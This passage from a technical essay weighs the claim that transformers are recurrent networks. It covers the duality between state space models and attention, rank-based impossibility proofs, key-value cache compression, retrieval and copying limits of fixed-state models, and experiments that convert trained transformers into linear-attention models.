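| Mamba-2 with 6 softmax attention layers | 5.95 | 61.0 |

Mamba-2 matched the transformer at this size. The hybrid in the last row is more relevant to the title. It replaced 6 of the 64 SSD layers with softmax attention and performed better than either pure design. In smaller models with 48 layers, perplexity was 8.60 with SSD alone, 8.68 for the transformer and 8.26 with six attention layers. If the two kinds of layer did the same job, mixing them would be unlikely to help. Dao and Gu suggest that the attention layers look up specific earlier tokens, so the SSD layers don't have to fit everything into their state.

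Imitating softmax doesn't explain Mamba-2's results either. Dao and Gu tried several feature maps that other researchers had designed to approximate softmax. In small models, Performer's feature map raised perplexity from 11.58 with no feature map to 12.21, and the best one tested only matched using none. Dao and Gu caution that the designers of these maps didn't have a decay mask in mind.

"Transformers are SSMs" also used the duality to translate design choices from transformers to SSMs, though a choice that works in one may fail in the other. In multi-query attention, which speeds up generation in transformers, all heads share one set of keys and values. The SSM counterpart had a perplexity of 12.62. Sharing queries and keys instead, as Mamba already did, lowered the perplexity to 11.66 with the same number of parameters and total state size.

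### Diagonal transitions

The first Mamba falls just outside the 2024 duality, but Hu and colleagues extended the result to diagonal transitions, which it uses. The numbers in the state of a diagonal SSM never mix, so each acts as a one-dimensional SSM with its own decay. The matrix $M$ is then a sum of $N$ attention matrices, each with its own mask and with queries and keys of length one.

If no decay is ever exactly zero, these $N$ tables merge into one. For a single number in the state, with query $c_t$ and key $b_s$,

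$$c_t\,(a_t \cdots a_{s+1})\,b_s = \left(c_t\, a_1 \cdots a_t\right)\left(\frac{b_s}{a_1 \cdots a_s}\right)$$

The decays are now part of the query and the key, and only the plain causal mask remains. Mamba computes its decays as exponentials, which are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every channel of the original Mamba is linear attention without a denominator. This form is of little use on a computer because, with a constant decay of 0.5, the factor on the key exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number by the 128th token.

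Hu and colleagues also found exactly when an SSM of any kind has a dual with a single mask of decay products and with queries and keys of length $N$. A column of $M$ is "new" if its entries from the diagonal down are not a linear combination of the same rows of the columns to its left. The dual exists if and only if all the nonzero entries of $M$ lie in blocks along the diagonal, each with at most $N$ new columns.

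Their example of a failure is a layer that returns every input unchanged, except that the last output also includes the first input. An SSM can do this with only two numbers in its state. One has a decay of 1 and holds the first input until the end, and the other has a decay of 0 and holds only the current input. But every column of $M$ except the last is new, so for 1,000 tokens, an attention layer with a single mask would need queries and keys of length 999. This SSM therefore has no attention dual of a comparable size, and softmax attention has no SSM dual. The duality holds only where the two families overlap.

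### Mamba-3 and the wider class

Lahoti and colleagues' Mamba-3 enlarges the overlap by letting the state rotate. It groups the numbers in the state into pairs, and at each step it shrinks each pair and rotates it by an angle that depends on the input. The rotations can be moved out of the recurrence by rotating the queries and keys by the accumulated angles instead. This leaves a single decay per step, so the SSD algorithm still works. Many transformers do something similar with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles fixed by their positions. Mamba-3 also writes a blend of the current and previous inputs into its state.

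*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) established which SSMs match masked linear attention when each number in the state may have its own mask. The two classes coincide, over real or complex numbers, under two conditions. First, a single change of coordinates must make all the transition matrices diagonal, whatever the input. This is possible exactly when each matrix is diagonalisable and any two of them commute. Second, the query, key and decay at each step must depend only on the current token, through the same rule at every step.

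Without the second condition, the theorem would be trivial. If a "key" could depend on everything before it, moving decays into the keys would work for any SSM with invertible transitions, and almost any linear recurrence would count as attention.

Rochau also gives a test that can show a layer isn't masked linear attention. In masked linear attention, the influence of token 1 on token 4 includes the product of the decays at tokens 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary multiplication doesn't depend on order, so swapping tokens 2 and 3 leaves that influence unchanged. If a swap changes it, the layer isn't masked linear attention of this kind. Models that use the delta rule, such as DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, generally have transitions whose order matters, so a swap can change the influence. Researchers also call these models linear attention, so the term now covers layers to which the 2024 duality doesn't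 apply.

The Mamba models all have transitions of the right type. However, Mamba and Mamba-2 compute their keys and decays from a short window of recent tokens, so they satisfy the second condition only if one treats the output of that window as the input. Mamba-3's blended write violates the second condition even then, so this theorem doesn't supply an attention form for Mamba-3, though one may exist.

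### Attention matrices from Mamba models

Researchers often use a transformer's attention weights as a rough guide to which tokens influenced which. An SSM doesn't explicitly compute such weights, but the matrix $M$ can serve the same purpose. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) computed $M$ for trained Mamba models in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Computing $M$ requires only the unrolling at the start of this section, not SSD, so it works for the diagonal transitions of the first Mamba.

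It produces a very large number of matrices. A small vision model built on Mamba has 384 channels in a layer, and each channel has its own $M$, which is a sum of $N$ tables. A comparable vision transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba produces about three orders of magnitude more matrices. They therefore averaged over the channels and applied attention rollout, a method from transformer research. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's average, to account for the connection that carries the input past the layer, and multiplies the results across layers. For an image classifier, one row of the product becomes a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the decision. A second method also weights the matrices by gradients, to show what contributed to a particular class.

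Ali and colleagues evaluated the heat maps with perturbation tests, which alter the parts of an input marked as important or unimportant and measure the effect on the model. They also used segmentation tests, which compare the map with the outline of the object, and ran tests on text. Mamba models scored comparably to transformers of similar size, which is reasonable evidence that $M$ is about as useful as attention weights for locating what a model relied on. The attention maps also look alike, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers took absolute values of the Mamba weights before drawing them, which hides their signs.

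$M$ gives the exact contribution of each input to each output when the decays, keys and queries are held fixed. Changing a token would also change those values, so an entry of $M$ doesn't measure its token's full effect. Attention weights in a transformer have the same limitation. $M$ also omits the convolution and gate around the recurrence in a Mamba block, and the gradient method has to add the gate separately.

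None of this lets researchers apply RNN tools to ordinary transformers. Those tools mostly examine the state. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier to read a fact from $h_t$, or follow how $h_t$ changes over a sentence. That would work for an SSD layer even if a program ran it as attention, because the keys, values and decays are enough to compute $h_t$. Any linear recurrence can be turned into a table of weights, but a table can be turned back into a recurrence with a state of $N$ numbers only if it is $N$-semiseparable. Softmax attention doesn't meet that condition for any fixed $N$, which is the basis of Hu and colleagues' impossibility result, mentioned earlier.

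## The case that every causal transformer is a recurrent network

The equations for an RNN don't limit the size of its state. Katharopoulos and colleagues relied on this to extend their claim from linear attention to transformers in general. They defined an RNN broadly, as any network with an internal state that each input modifies, and wrote that under this definition "every transformer can be seen as a recurrent neural network".

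"Transformers are RNNs" also calls an exact linear form of softmax attention "infeasible", because its feature map would have infinitely many dimensions. This is compatible with the paper's remark that the recurrent form covers softmax "in theory", since a recurrence can exist mathematically even if no computer can run it. The paper doesn't write out the recurrence for softmax, but three later groups did, each putting something different in the state.

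### The cache as a growing state

The simplest version uses the key-value cache. Oren and colleagues let the state at step $t$ be two tables, $K_t$ and $V_t$, with one row for each token so far. The update adds a row to each:

$$K_t = \begin{pmatrix} K_{t-1} \\ k_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_t = \begin{pmatrix} V_{t-1} \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to the new query and the two tables, without approximation. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, every token adds 128 numbers to each head's state, which holds 128,000 numbers after 1,000 tokens.

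Oren and colleagues classify a trained transformer as an RNN with an unbounded state, because it can process as many tokens as the memory allows and never drops a row. They apply the same argument to transformers that run without a cache and recompute the old keys and values at every step. One could argue that the state has a limit in practice, which they dispute, since developers train language models with a maximum context length and the models often do badly beyond it.

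### Softmax as infinitely many recurrences

Mongaras and Larson quote the 2020 remark about softmax as the inspiration for their work. Their state never gains rows. It is the state of the infinite sum of RNNs described earlier, which has one RNN for each power of the query-key score.

To derive these RNNs, Mongaras and Larson have to separate the query from the key inside $(q \cdot k)^n$. Take $q = (1, 2)$ and $k = (3, 1)$, so that $q \cdot k = 5$ and the square is 25. List every product of two entries of $q$, which gives $(1, 2, 2, 4)$, and do the same for $k$, which gives $(9, 3, 3, 1)$. The dot product of the two lists is $9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25$. The same method works for any power. If $k^{\otimes n}$ is the list of all products of $n$ entries of $k$, the recurrence for the $n$-th power is

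$$H_t^{(n)} = H_{t-1}^{(n)} + k_t^{\otimes n}\, v_t^{\top}$$

and the numerator of softmax attention is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n!}\, \left(q_t^{\otimes n}\right)^{\top} H_t^{(n)}$$

with the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ already applied to the query. The denominator has the same expansion with every value replaced by 1.

Each list has duplicates, such as the two 2s and the two 3s above. A program can store one copy and count it twice. The savings are considerable for higher powers, as Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, worked out. For keys and values of 64 numbers, the state sizes per head are as follows, leaving out the denominator:

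| Power | Full state | Without duplicates | Tokens in a cache of the reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Second | 262,144 | 133,120 | 1,040 |
| Third | 16,777,216 | 2,928,640 | 22,880 |
| Fourth | 1,073,741,824 | 49,054,720 | 383,240 |

Heinsen and Kozachkov argue that a few powers are enough in practice. They stop at the cube, which requires storing about 3.1 million numbers per head, including the denominator. A cache exceeds that size after about 24,300 tokens. In their tests, this version matched softmax attention to within about the rounding error of 16-bit numbers, a format many AI systems use. If that held for trained models, an RNN with a large but fixed state could replace softmax attention with hardly any loss.

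The tests are weak evidence for this, because Heinsen and Kozachkov used random queries, keys and values instead of a trained model. Random vectors seldom produce a score above about 3. The random values also largely cancel out when averaged, so a typical correct output at the end of a 100,000-token sequence is only about 0.005, which makes a small absolute error easy to achieve. The approximation does much worse when a head has to pick out one token. If one token has a score of 7 and 999 others have a score of 0, softmax attention gives the high-scoring token 52% of the weight, while the series up to the cube gives it 8%.

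After $t$ tokens, the $t$ keys and values stored in the cache determine every entry of every $H_t^{(n)}$. The full infinite state therefore contains no information that the cache lacks, and the cache is a finite representation of it.

### One recurrence for each query

In *Attention as an RNN*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) keep the state small by fixing the query. Their recurrence goes through the tokens and updates three quantities: a weighted sum of values $a$, the sum of the weights $c$, and the highest query-key score so far $m$.

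$$m_k = \max(m_{k-1}, s_k)$$

$$a_k = a_{k-1}\, e^{m_{k-1} - m_k} + v_k\, e^{s_k - m_k}$$

$$c_k = c_{k-1}\, e^{m_{k-1} - m_k} + e^{s_k - m_k}$$

The output is $a/c$. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer and doesn't affect the result. For scores of 0, 1 and 2 and values of 10, 20 and 30, $a$ goes from 10 to 23.68 to 38.71, and $c$ goes from 1 to 1.368 to 1.503. The final output is 25.75, the same as softmax attention gives.

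With 64-dimensional vectors, this state holds 130 numbers, including the query, however many tokens the recurrence reads. It is also exact, unlike a state built from a fixed number of powers. But every token in a transformer has its own query, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that each new token needs a new RNN, which has to go through all the earlier tokens again. On this account, a transformer layer is a collection of RNNs that grows with each token. A sequence of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 RNNs and 500,500 updates, and the earlier keys and values have to stay in memory for later queries.

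Feng and colleagues therefore designed a different layer, Aaren, in which every position shares one learned query. A single recurrence can then process the whole sequence in constant memory. They compared Aaren with transformers on 38 datasets covering robot control, event prediction, and the forecasting and classification of time series. Results were broadly similar. For example, Aaren had the higher average accuracy on seven of the ten classification datasets. None of the tasks was language modelling, where having a separate query for each token probably matters more. Aaren's success also can't show that transformers are RNNs, because Aaren removes the separate queries that stopped the transformer from being a single RNN.

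The International Conference on Machine Learning lists a shorter version of the work under a more cautious title, *Viewing Attention as a Recurrent Neural Network*. That version's abstract keeps the claim about attention but drops the preprint's claim that transformers can be viewed as variants of RNNs.

### Compressing the cache

Oren and colleagues used their account to ask how much of the growing state a trained transformer needs. They capped the number of rows at $k$, which turns the model into an RNN with a bounded state, and looked for a good rule for dropping rows. Their rule, TOVA (Token Omission Via Attention), requires no training. Once the cap is reached, each step drops the row for the token with the lowest attention weight from the current query, averaged over the heads in a layer.

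They tested the rule on several language models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, using a full cache of 4,096 tokens as the standard of comparison:

| Task | Share of the full cache | Result with TOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of books (PG-19) | 1/8 | Perplexity within 0.4 of the full model |
| Summarising in answer to a question (SQuALITY) | 1/8 to 1/4 | Within one point of the full model |
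| Answering questions about research papers (QASPER) | 1/2 | Within one point of the full model |
| Writing stories, with GPT-4 as judge | 1/8 | GPT-4 preferred the full model's story in 19% of cases |
| Writing stories, with GPT-4 as judge | 1/4 | GPT-4 preferred the full model's story in 6% of cases |

For LLaMA-2-7B, cutting the cache to 512 tokens let one graphics card process 70 sequences at once instead of 8 and generate text 4.8 times as fast. With the same small cache, the model processed up to 70,000 tokens of a book, and its perplexity rose by less than 0.5. TOVA did better than the older compression rules in the comparison, which needed at least half the cache to match the full model on the book task.

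The rule mostly kept recent tokens, but about a quarter of the rows belonged to older tokens. It kept the first token to the end of the text. Punctuation and possessive endings also lasted much longer than average.

Oren and colleagues conclude that trained transformers often behave like RNNs with bounded states. The book results support this, but perplexity isn't a sensitive test of what the model has lost, because most words in a book are probably predictable from nearby text. QASPER is more demanding because the answer may depend on one detail many pages back, and the model needed half its cache on that test. The story results are less impressive than they look because the full model's stories averaged 1,566 tokens, so a cache of 1,024 dropped only about a third of a typical story.

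### Taking softmax apart

Mongaras and Larson used their expansion to find out which parts of softmax attention matter. In the 300-million-parameter models mentioned earlier, a vector norm worked as well as the softmax denominator on three text collections. The kind of norm made no difference. Replacing the norm with a learned gate gave slightly worse results and caused sudden jumps in the loss during training. Dividing by the sequence length gave results similar to softmax, but training was unstable. The norm still performed about as well as softmax in models of about 2 billion parameters and on sequences of 4,096 tokens, although some of these runs ended early for lack of time.

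The exponential was much harder to replace. Models with a ReLU-based linear score did clearly worse, whether they had a norm or a gate. When Mongaras and Larson approximated the exponential with its Taylor series, the loss fell steadily as they added powers, and by the tenth power it was almost the same as for softmax. Adding powers to linear attention with ReLU or elu(x) + 1 also helped, but even with ten powers it still did worse than softmax. They suspect this is because these feature maps restrict queries and keys to a small part of the available space.

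These results support the infinite-state account's explanation that linear attention does worse because it has only one of the recurrences. But running the models as recurrent networks would be impractical. At their head size of 64, a recurrent version with all the powers up to the tenth would need to store about 47 trillion numbers per head, even without duplicates. The experiment was possible because a program can compute the same powers directly from the query-key scores, as attention does. In the published abstract, Mongaras and Larson also limit their main claim by describing linear attention as a first-order approximation of the softmax numerator, not of softmax attention as a whole.

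The second power gives a state small enough to use. In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) started from a simplified Mamba-2, squared its query-key scores and restored the denominator, which is safe because squares are never negative. The state holds about 135,000 numbers per head and takes less memory than a cache once the sequence exceeds roughly 1,058 tokens. In models of about 300 and 700 million parameters, with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, the test loss was close to that of softmax attention. The model was also slightly better than softmax at finding a password hidden in a long text, and much better than Mamba-2.

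However, the second-order model also had a decay mask and a short convolution that the softmax model lacked, so we can't attribute its performance to the second-order state alone. When Mongaras and Larson kept those additions and replaced the square with the exponential, the loss fell slightly below that of softmax attention. The higher powers therefore still seem to help, but using all of them requires the cache again.

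### The triviality objection

The main objection to calling every causal transformer an RNN is that the same argument works for any causal function. Suppose the output at step $t$ is some function $F$ of the inputs so far. Let the state be a list of those inputs:

$$h_t = (h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = F(h_t)$$

A program that reads digits one at a time and reports, after each, whether the number so far is prime has the form of an RNN. Its state is the list of digits, its update adds a digit, and its output step does all the computation needed to test whether the number is prime. If this program counts as an RNN, then every causal transformer is an RNN simply because it is causal, and the proof requires no knowledge of attention.

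A defender can reply that the key-value cache is more than a list of inputs. A transformer encoder that has no causal mask and starts again each time a token arrives is also a causal function, since its latest output depends only on the tokens so far. But in every layer after the first, each new token changes the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the program has to recompute them, whereas in a causal transformer they never change. This difference is real, but it is just the ordinary reason key-value caching works, and engineers were using caches before Oren and colleagues called the cache a state.

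The infinite-state version is a stronger claim because it requires each past token to add its own separate contribution to the state, and many causal functions don't work this way. For example, a digit's contribution to the length of the longest run of identical digits so far depends on its neighbours. Still, this property is already visible in the formula for softmax attention, which is one sum over past tokens divided by another. Feng and colleagues' version avoids the objection most clearly, since its state has a constant size and its update is a nontrivial computation. But that version describes attention for one query, and a causal transformer needs a new query at every step.

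The other reply is that a description can apply to everything and still be useful. Every curve in the plane has an equation in polar coordinates, but a spiral's polar equation is worth using because it is much simpler than the usual one. Similarly, thinking of the cache as a state leads to the question of how small the state can be, which a definition can't answer. Oren and colleagues found by experiment that LLaMA-2 predicted the next word of a novel almost as well after dropping seven-eighths of its cache, whereas a primality tester that dropped seven-eighths of its digits would be useless.

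This reply only partly succeeds. Researchers had already developed several ways to compress the cache, and Oren and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had connected these to RNNs. The recurrent view gave these methods a common description but wasn't needed to invent them. The experiments on the softmax denominator didn't depend on it either, since replacing a denominator requires only the attention formula. The 2026 model is a better example, because the recurrence determined what to build and how much memory it would take.

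The description's usefulness doesn't answer the objection that the claim is nearly empty. On the broad definition, "Transformers are RNNs" is true of causal transformers, but every other causal model is an RNN too. The informative results all concern how large the state is, how it changes, and how much of it a model can lose.

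## The case that ordinary transformers are not recurrent networks

People who reject the titles use "RNN" in its usual sense, for a model with a fixed-size state. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to attention, describes RNNs this way. "SSM" is restricted in the same way. A growing key-value cache doesn't make a transformer an RNN in this sense, so the dispute depends on the mathematical question of whether any fixed-size state can reproduce softmax attention at every sequence length.

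The answer is no. However, the proof by Hu and colleagues covers only SSMs, and RNNs in general need a different argument.

### The rank argument

As shown earlier, an SSM with $N$ numbers in its state produces a table of weights in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. To show that softmax attention isn't an SSM, it is enough to find queries and keys whose softmax weights contain a block of higher rank. Hu and colleagues use the single number $i$ as the query for token $i$ and the single number $j$ as the key for token $j$, so the score of token $i$ against token $j$ is $i \times j$.

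Take rows 3 and 4 and columns 1 and 2, a block that lies entirely below the diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\4&8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}e^3&e^6\\e^4&e^8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}20.1&403\\54.6&2981\end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the second entry is twice the first in both rows, so the block has rank one. On the right, the second entry is 20.1 times the first in the top row and 54.6 times in the bottom row. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so this block has rank two, and an SSM with a single number in its state can't produce it.

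Softmax also divides each row by its total, about 8,527 for row 3 and 9.05 million for row 4. This doesn't change the rank, because both entries in a row shrink by the same factor and the ratios are still 20.1 and 54.6.

Larger blocks also have full rank. Row $i$ consists of the powers $x, x^2, x^3, \ldots$ of the number $x = e^i$. If the first $m$ columns were linearly dependent across $m$ different rows, then some polynomial $c_1 x + c_2 x^2 + \cdots + c_m x^m$, with coefficients not all zero, would equal zero at $m$ different positive values of $x$. It would also equal zero at $x = 0$, giving it $m + 1$ roots, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $m$ has at most $m$ roots. The columns are therefore independent, and the block has rank $m$.

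A state space model (SSM) with a state of 16 numbers cannot reproduce ordinary attention over 33 tokens. The last 17 rows and first 17 columns of the attention matrix form a block of rank 17, and the SSM can only produce such blocks with rank 16 or less. An SSM with a larger state fails in the same way on a longer sequence.

The argument concerns exact equality. If the scores were divided by 100, the two-by-two block would still have rank two, but a rank-one block could match every entry to within about 0.3%.

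### Why other RNNs need a separate argument

Hu and colleagues also conclude that no RNN of fixed size can represent softmax attention exactly, but they wrongly treat this as equivalent to the result for SSMs. The rank argument works because an SSM's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights form a table whose rank one can check. An RNN with a nonlinear update or output need not have such a table.

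If numbers could have unlimited digits, the conclusion would even be false. Let the tokens be digits from 1 to 9, and let the state be a single number with the update

$$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + x_t}{10}$$

After the tokens 3, 1 and 4, the state is 0.413, whose decimal digits are the whole history in reverse. A nonlinear output function could read the digits back and compute softmax attention from them. An RNN with one number in its state could then reproduce any causal model that reads these tokens. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sound argument has to be based on the number of bits in the state.

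In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) define an RNN as a model whose state consists of a certain number of finite-precision values and whose update and output can be any functions. This definition covers Mamba, linear attention and even TOVA, the rule Oren and colleagues used to cap the size of a transformer's cache.

The simplest task they consider is to read $n$ tokens, then a position $i$, and report the $i$-th token. An RNN reads the tokens before it receives $i$, so it must answer using only $i$ and its state after the last token. Suppose there are three tokens, each 0 or 1, and the state has two bits. There are eight possible sequences but only four states, so at least two sequences must lead to the same state. If these are 100 and 101, for example, the RNN will give the same answer for both when asked for the third token, and that answer will be wrong for at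 least one of them.

In general, the state needs about $n$ bits. Wen and colleagues proved that any RNN whose memory grows more slowly than $n$ fails at this task once $n$ is large enough. The same holds for finding the token that followed a given word and for checking how often a token appeared. Letting the RNN write out its reasoning first (a "chain of thought") doesn't help, because everything it writes depends only on the state and the question.

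A transformer with a fixed number of layers and dimensions can do all of these tasks. Its cache grows with $n$, and in the proof the precision of its numbers can also grow with the logarithm of $n$. One token among $n$ must score about $\ln n$ higher than the others to receive most of the softmax weight, so the required gap grows from about 7 for a thousand tokens to about 14 for a million.

An ordinary RNN can keep reading longer text without a larger state, although it may forget more. A defender of the titles could reply that a transformer with a maximum context length is also an RNN in the usual sense, if it is given a fixed state big enough for the full cache at that length. But doubling the maximum length would then mean doubling the state.

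### A retrieval problem in disguise

Some tasks depend on retrieval even though this isn't obvious. One is IsTree, in which a model reads a list of the links in a network of $n$ nodes and decides whether the network is a tree, meaning exactly one path joins any two nodes.

A transformer can determine whether a graph is a tree by writing out a walk through the graph and looking up each link as it goes, but an RNN with a fixed-size state fails at this task once the graph is large enough. In a six-node example, nodes 1 and 2 link to hub 5, nodes 3 and 4 link to hub 6, and one last link joins two consecutively numbered non-hub nodes. If it joins 2 and 3, it connects the two halves and the graph is a tree. If it joins 1 and 2, it creates a loop and leaves the halves disconnected. An RNN that reads this link last must already have stored, for every consecutive pair of non-hub nodes, whether the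 two share a hub. In a graph of this kind with $n$ nodes, that takes $n - 3$ bits.

Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and transformers of 0.5 to 2 million parameters on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither kind of model learned the task without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the transformers did consistently better than Mamba, whose accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew. All the models were almost perfect when they could search the text they had read.

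These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain them. For 64 nodes, it requires a state of only 61 bits, which would fit in two 32-bit numbers, and Mamba's state is larger than that. The models probably had enough memory but didn't learn to use it well.

### Adding one transformer layer

Wen and colleagues also proved that adding a single transformer layer on top of a simple linear RNN removes the limitation. The combined model can do all the retrieval tasks and, with a chain of thought, can solve any problem an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time. The RNN keeps track of its place in the computation and writes intermediate results into the text, and the attention layer looks them up later.

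This is evidence against the view that transformers are RNNs with a fixed state. If they were, adding a transformer layer to an RNN would produce another fixed-state RNN, which couldn't do these tasks either.

A transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any constant-size RNN with a chain of thought, though it may take many more steps, whereas such an RNN cannot simulate every transformer. If simulation were the standard, "RNNs are transformers" would be easier to defend than the 2020 title "Transformers are RNNs".

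A test on real text supports the same conclusion. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Wen and colleagues chose 350 questions that a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid of the two could all answer from the relevant paragraphs alone, then added up to six irrelevant ones. Mamba's accuracy fell the most. The hybrid, with only four attention layers, did much better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models stayed accurate, so the added length alone did not cause the drop in accuracy.

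### Copying

Copying a text is the most demanding form of retrieval, because the model has to recover every token. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model with a finite set of states can't correctly copy more different texts than it has states, because its state after reading a text determines everything it will write. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters. A model with a 40-bit state has 1.1 trillion states, so it can copy at most 0.8% of those strings correctly.

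A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings by searching the original for the last few tokens it wrote, then writing the token that follows them. This method fails only if a run of that length occurs twice in the original. Jelassi and colleagues found signs that trained transformers do something similar. Their model's accuracy held up when they inserted repeated runs of up to four tokens and began to fall at five.

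"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" reports experiments with models of about 160 million parameters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with a suitable way of encoding position copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

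The same weakness appeared in language models that other researchers had already trained. A transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up one person's number in a phone book with at least 70 entries. The Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text, so the weakness was specific to retrieval.

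The order of the information also matters. In one version of a lookup task, the search term, a run of tokens, came before the text. Mamba then performed perfectly, even on texts longer than those in training, because it could ignore everything but the match. When the search term came after the text, Mamba did poorly. One would expect this from the memory argument, since only the second version requires a model to store the whole text.

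The theorems guarantee that a fixed state will fail at some length, but in practice models fail much sooner because they don't learn to store and retrieve text efficiently. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models failed on texts that their states could have held.

### The gap in recent models

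Mongaras and Larson measured how much several later additions to linear attention reduce loss in models of about 300 million parameters trained on web text.

| Linear attention model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Without a feature map or softmax-style denominator | 3.13 |
| With a convolution that mixes each token with the one before | 2.93 |
| With a decay mask | 2.88 |
| With the convolution and the mask | 2.77 |
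| With both, and a learned scale for each value | 2.76 |

The total improvement is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from about 23 to 16, but the best model in the table still did worse than softmax attention. Squaring the query-key scores closed most of the remaining gap, though it required a much larger state.

Many large models keep some softmax layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters has 60 layers that mix information between tokens, and 15 of them use full softmax attention. The largest Zamba2 model uses attention in 13 of its 81 layer positions. Fichtl and colleagues report that MiniMax-01 uses softmax attention in one of every eight layers because its linear layers are poor at retrieval.

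*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. Its developers kept the full attention layers even though they found, in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, that Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points compared with Gated DeltaNet.

These designs are indirect evidence, since developers choose an architecture for many reasons. But softmax layers use a lot of compute and memory on long texts, so developers have good reason to drop any they don't need. A hybrid also doesn't have a fixed-size state. If a quarter of its layers keep a cache, that cache is about a quarter of the usual size but still grows with every token.

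### Converting trained transformers

The best reply to this argument is that exact equality is too strict a standard. If a fixed-state model can replace a trained transformer with little loss in performance, then the transformer was behaving much like an RNN, whatever the theorems imply about extremely long inputs. Researchers have tested this by replacing a transformer's attention layers and training the resulting model, the "student", to imitate the original, the "teacher".

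In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters, into a model with no softmax attention. They first trained a feature map for each layer so that linear attention would imitate the layer's original output. Then they copied the result into a Mamba-2 layer with every decay set to 1 and trained the whole model further. The conversion used 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to train Pythia-1B.

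| Test | Teacher | Converted model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 13.86 | 14.01 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions (%) | 56.99 | 53.24 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the best ending (%) | 47.16 | 42.38 |
| Lambada, predicting a passage's last word (%) | 42.07 | 32.74 |

The perplexity is impressively close, but it probably overstates the student's ability, because the student had just trained on text from the same collection. The student's performance dropped most on Lambada. In about 80% of Lambada's passages the missing word has already appeared, so a model can often succeed by recalling it. Again, a shortage of memory can't explain the drop, because the passages are short and the student's 32-megabyte state could in principle store around 17 million tokens.

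In return, the student's memory use stays constant as the sequence grows, whereas the teacher's cache takes 2 gigabytes per sequence at 16,000 tokens. At that length, the student can generate text 8.5 times as fast as the teacher on the same graphics card when each runs at its best batch size, but at 1,000 tokens it is slower.

Conversions that keep some attention can do better on long texts. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two transformers with Gated DeltaNet. They compared the results with earlier conversions, including some with no attention layers. In the retrieval tests, models had to find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table gives average scores in percent, with the teacher's score in brackets.

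| Converted model | Softmax layers kept | Retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | None | 0.1 (100.0) | 10.6 (49.0) |
| Llamba-3B | None | 0.7 (94.1) | 14.3 (30.5) |
| Raje and colleagues, from Qwen3-4B | 9 of 36 | 100.0 (99.9) | 67.6 (81.1) |
| Raje and colleagues, from MiMo-7B | 9 of 36 | 97.7 (97.0) | 72.2 (77.3) |

The attention layers don't account for all of the difference, because the training methods also differed. An earlier hybrid made from Qwen3-4B scored only 58% on retrieval. Raje and colleagues had their students write their own text while the teacher graded every token, so that the students learned to recover from their own mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a student trained this way for 400 million tokens scored 33.3%. Students trained for as long on text from a dataset or from the teacher scored about 17%.

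### Approximation and identity

Converting softmax attention now works well enough to be useful, but it takes billions of tokens of training and produces a model with different weights and outputs. The theorems of 2020 and 2024 describe a very different process, which needs no training and leaves a layer's outputs unchanged. Song, Athiwaratkun and Xu (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, call conversion "still brittle". They note that copying the teacher's attention weights into a Gated DeltaNet layer leaves its decay and gates undetermined, because softmax attention has no equivalent of either.

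In the two-step conversion by Moudgil and colleagues, the loss occurs in the first step, from softmax to linear attention, which is approximate. The second step, from linear attention to Mamba-2, starts from an exact match, as expected from the 2024 duality. After the first step alone, perplexity was 25.71, nearly double the teacher's. Further training brought it down to 14.01 by adjusting the rest of the model to work with the new layers.

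A small average error can also hide large errors on particular inputs, as the converted Pythia's Lambada score shows. Errors can accumulate, too. A student with a 99.9% chance of producing the same next token as its teacher at each step would have only about a 37% chance of matching the teacher for 1,000 tokens in a row.

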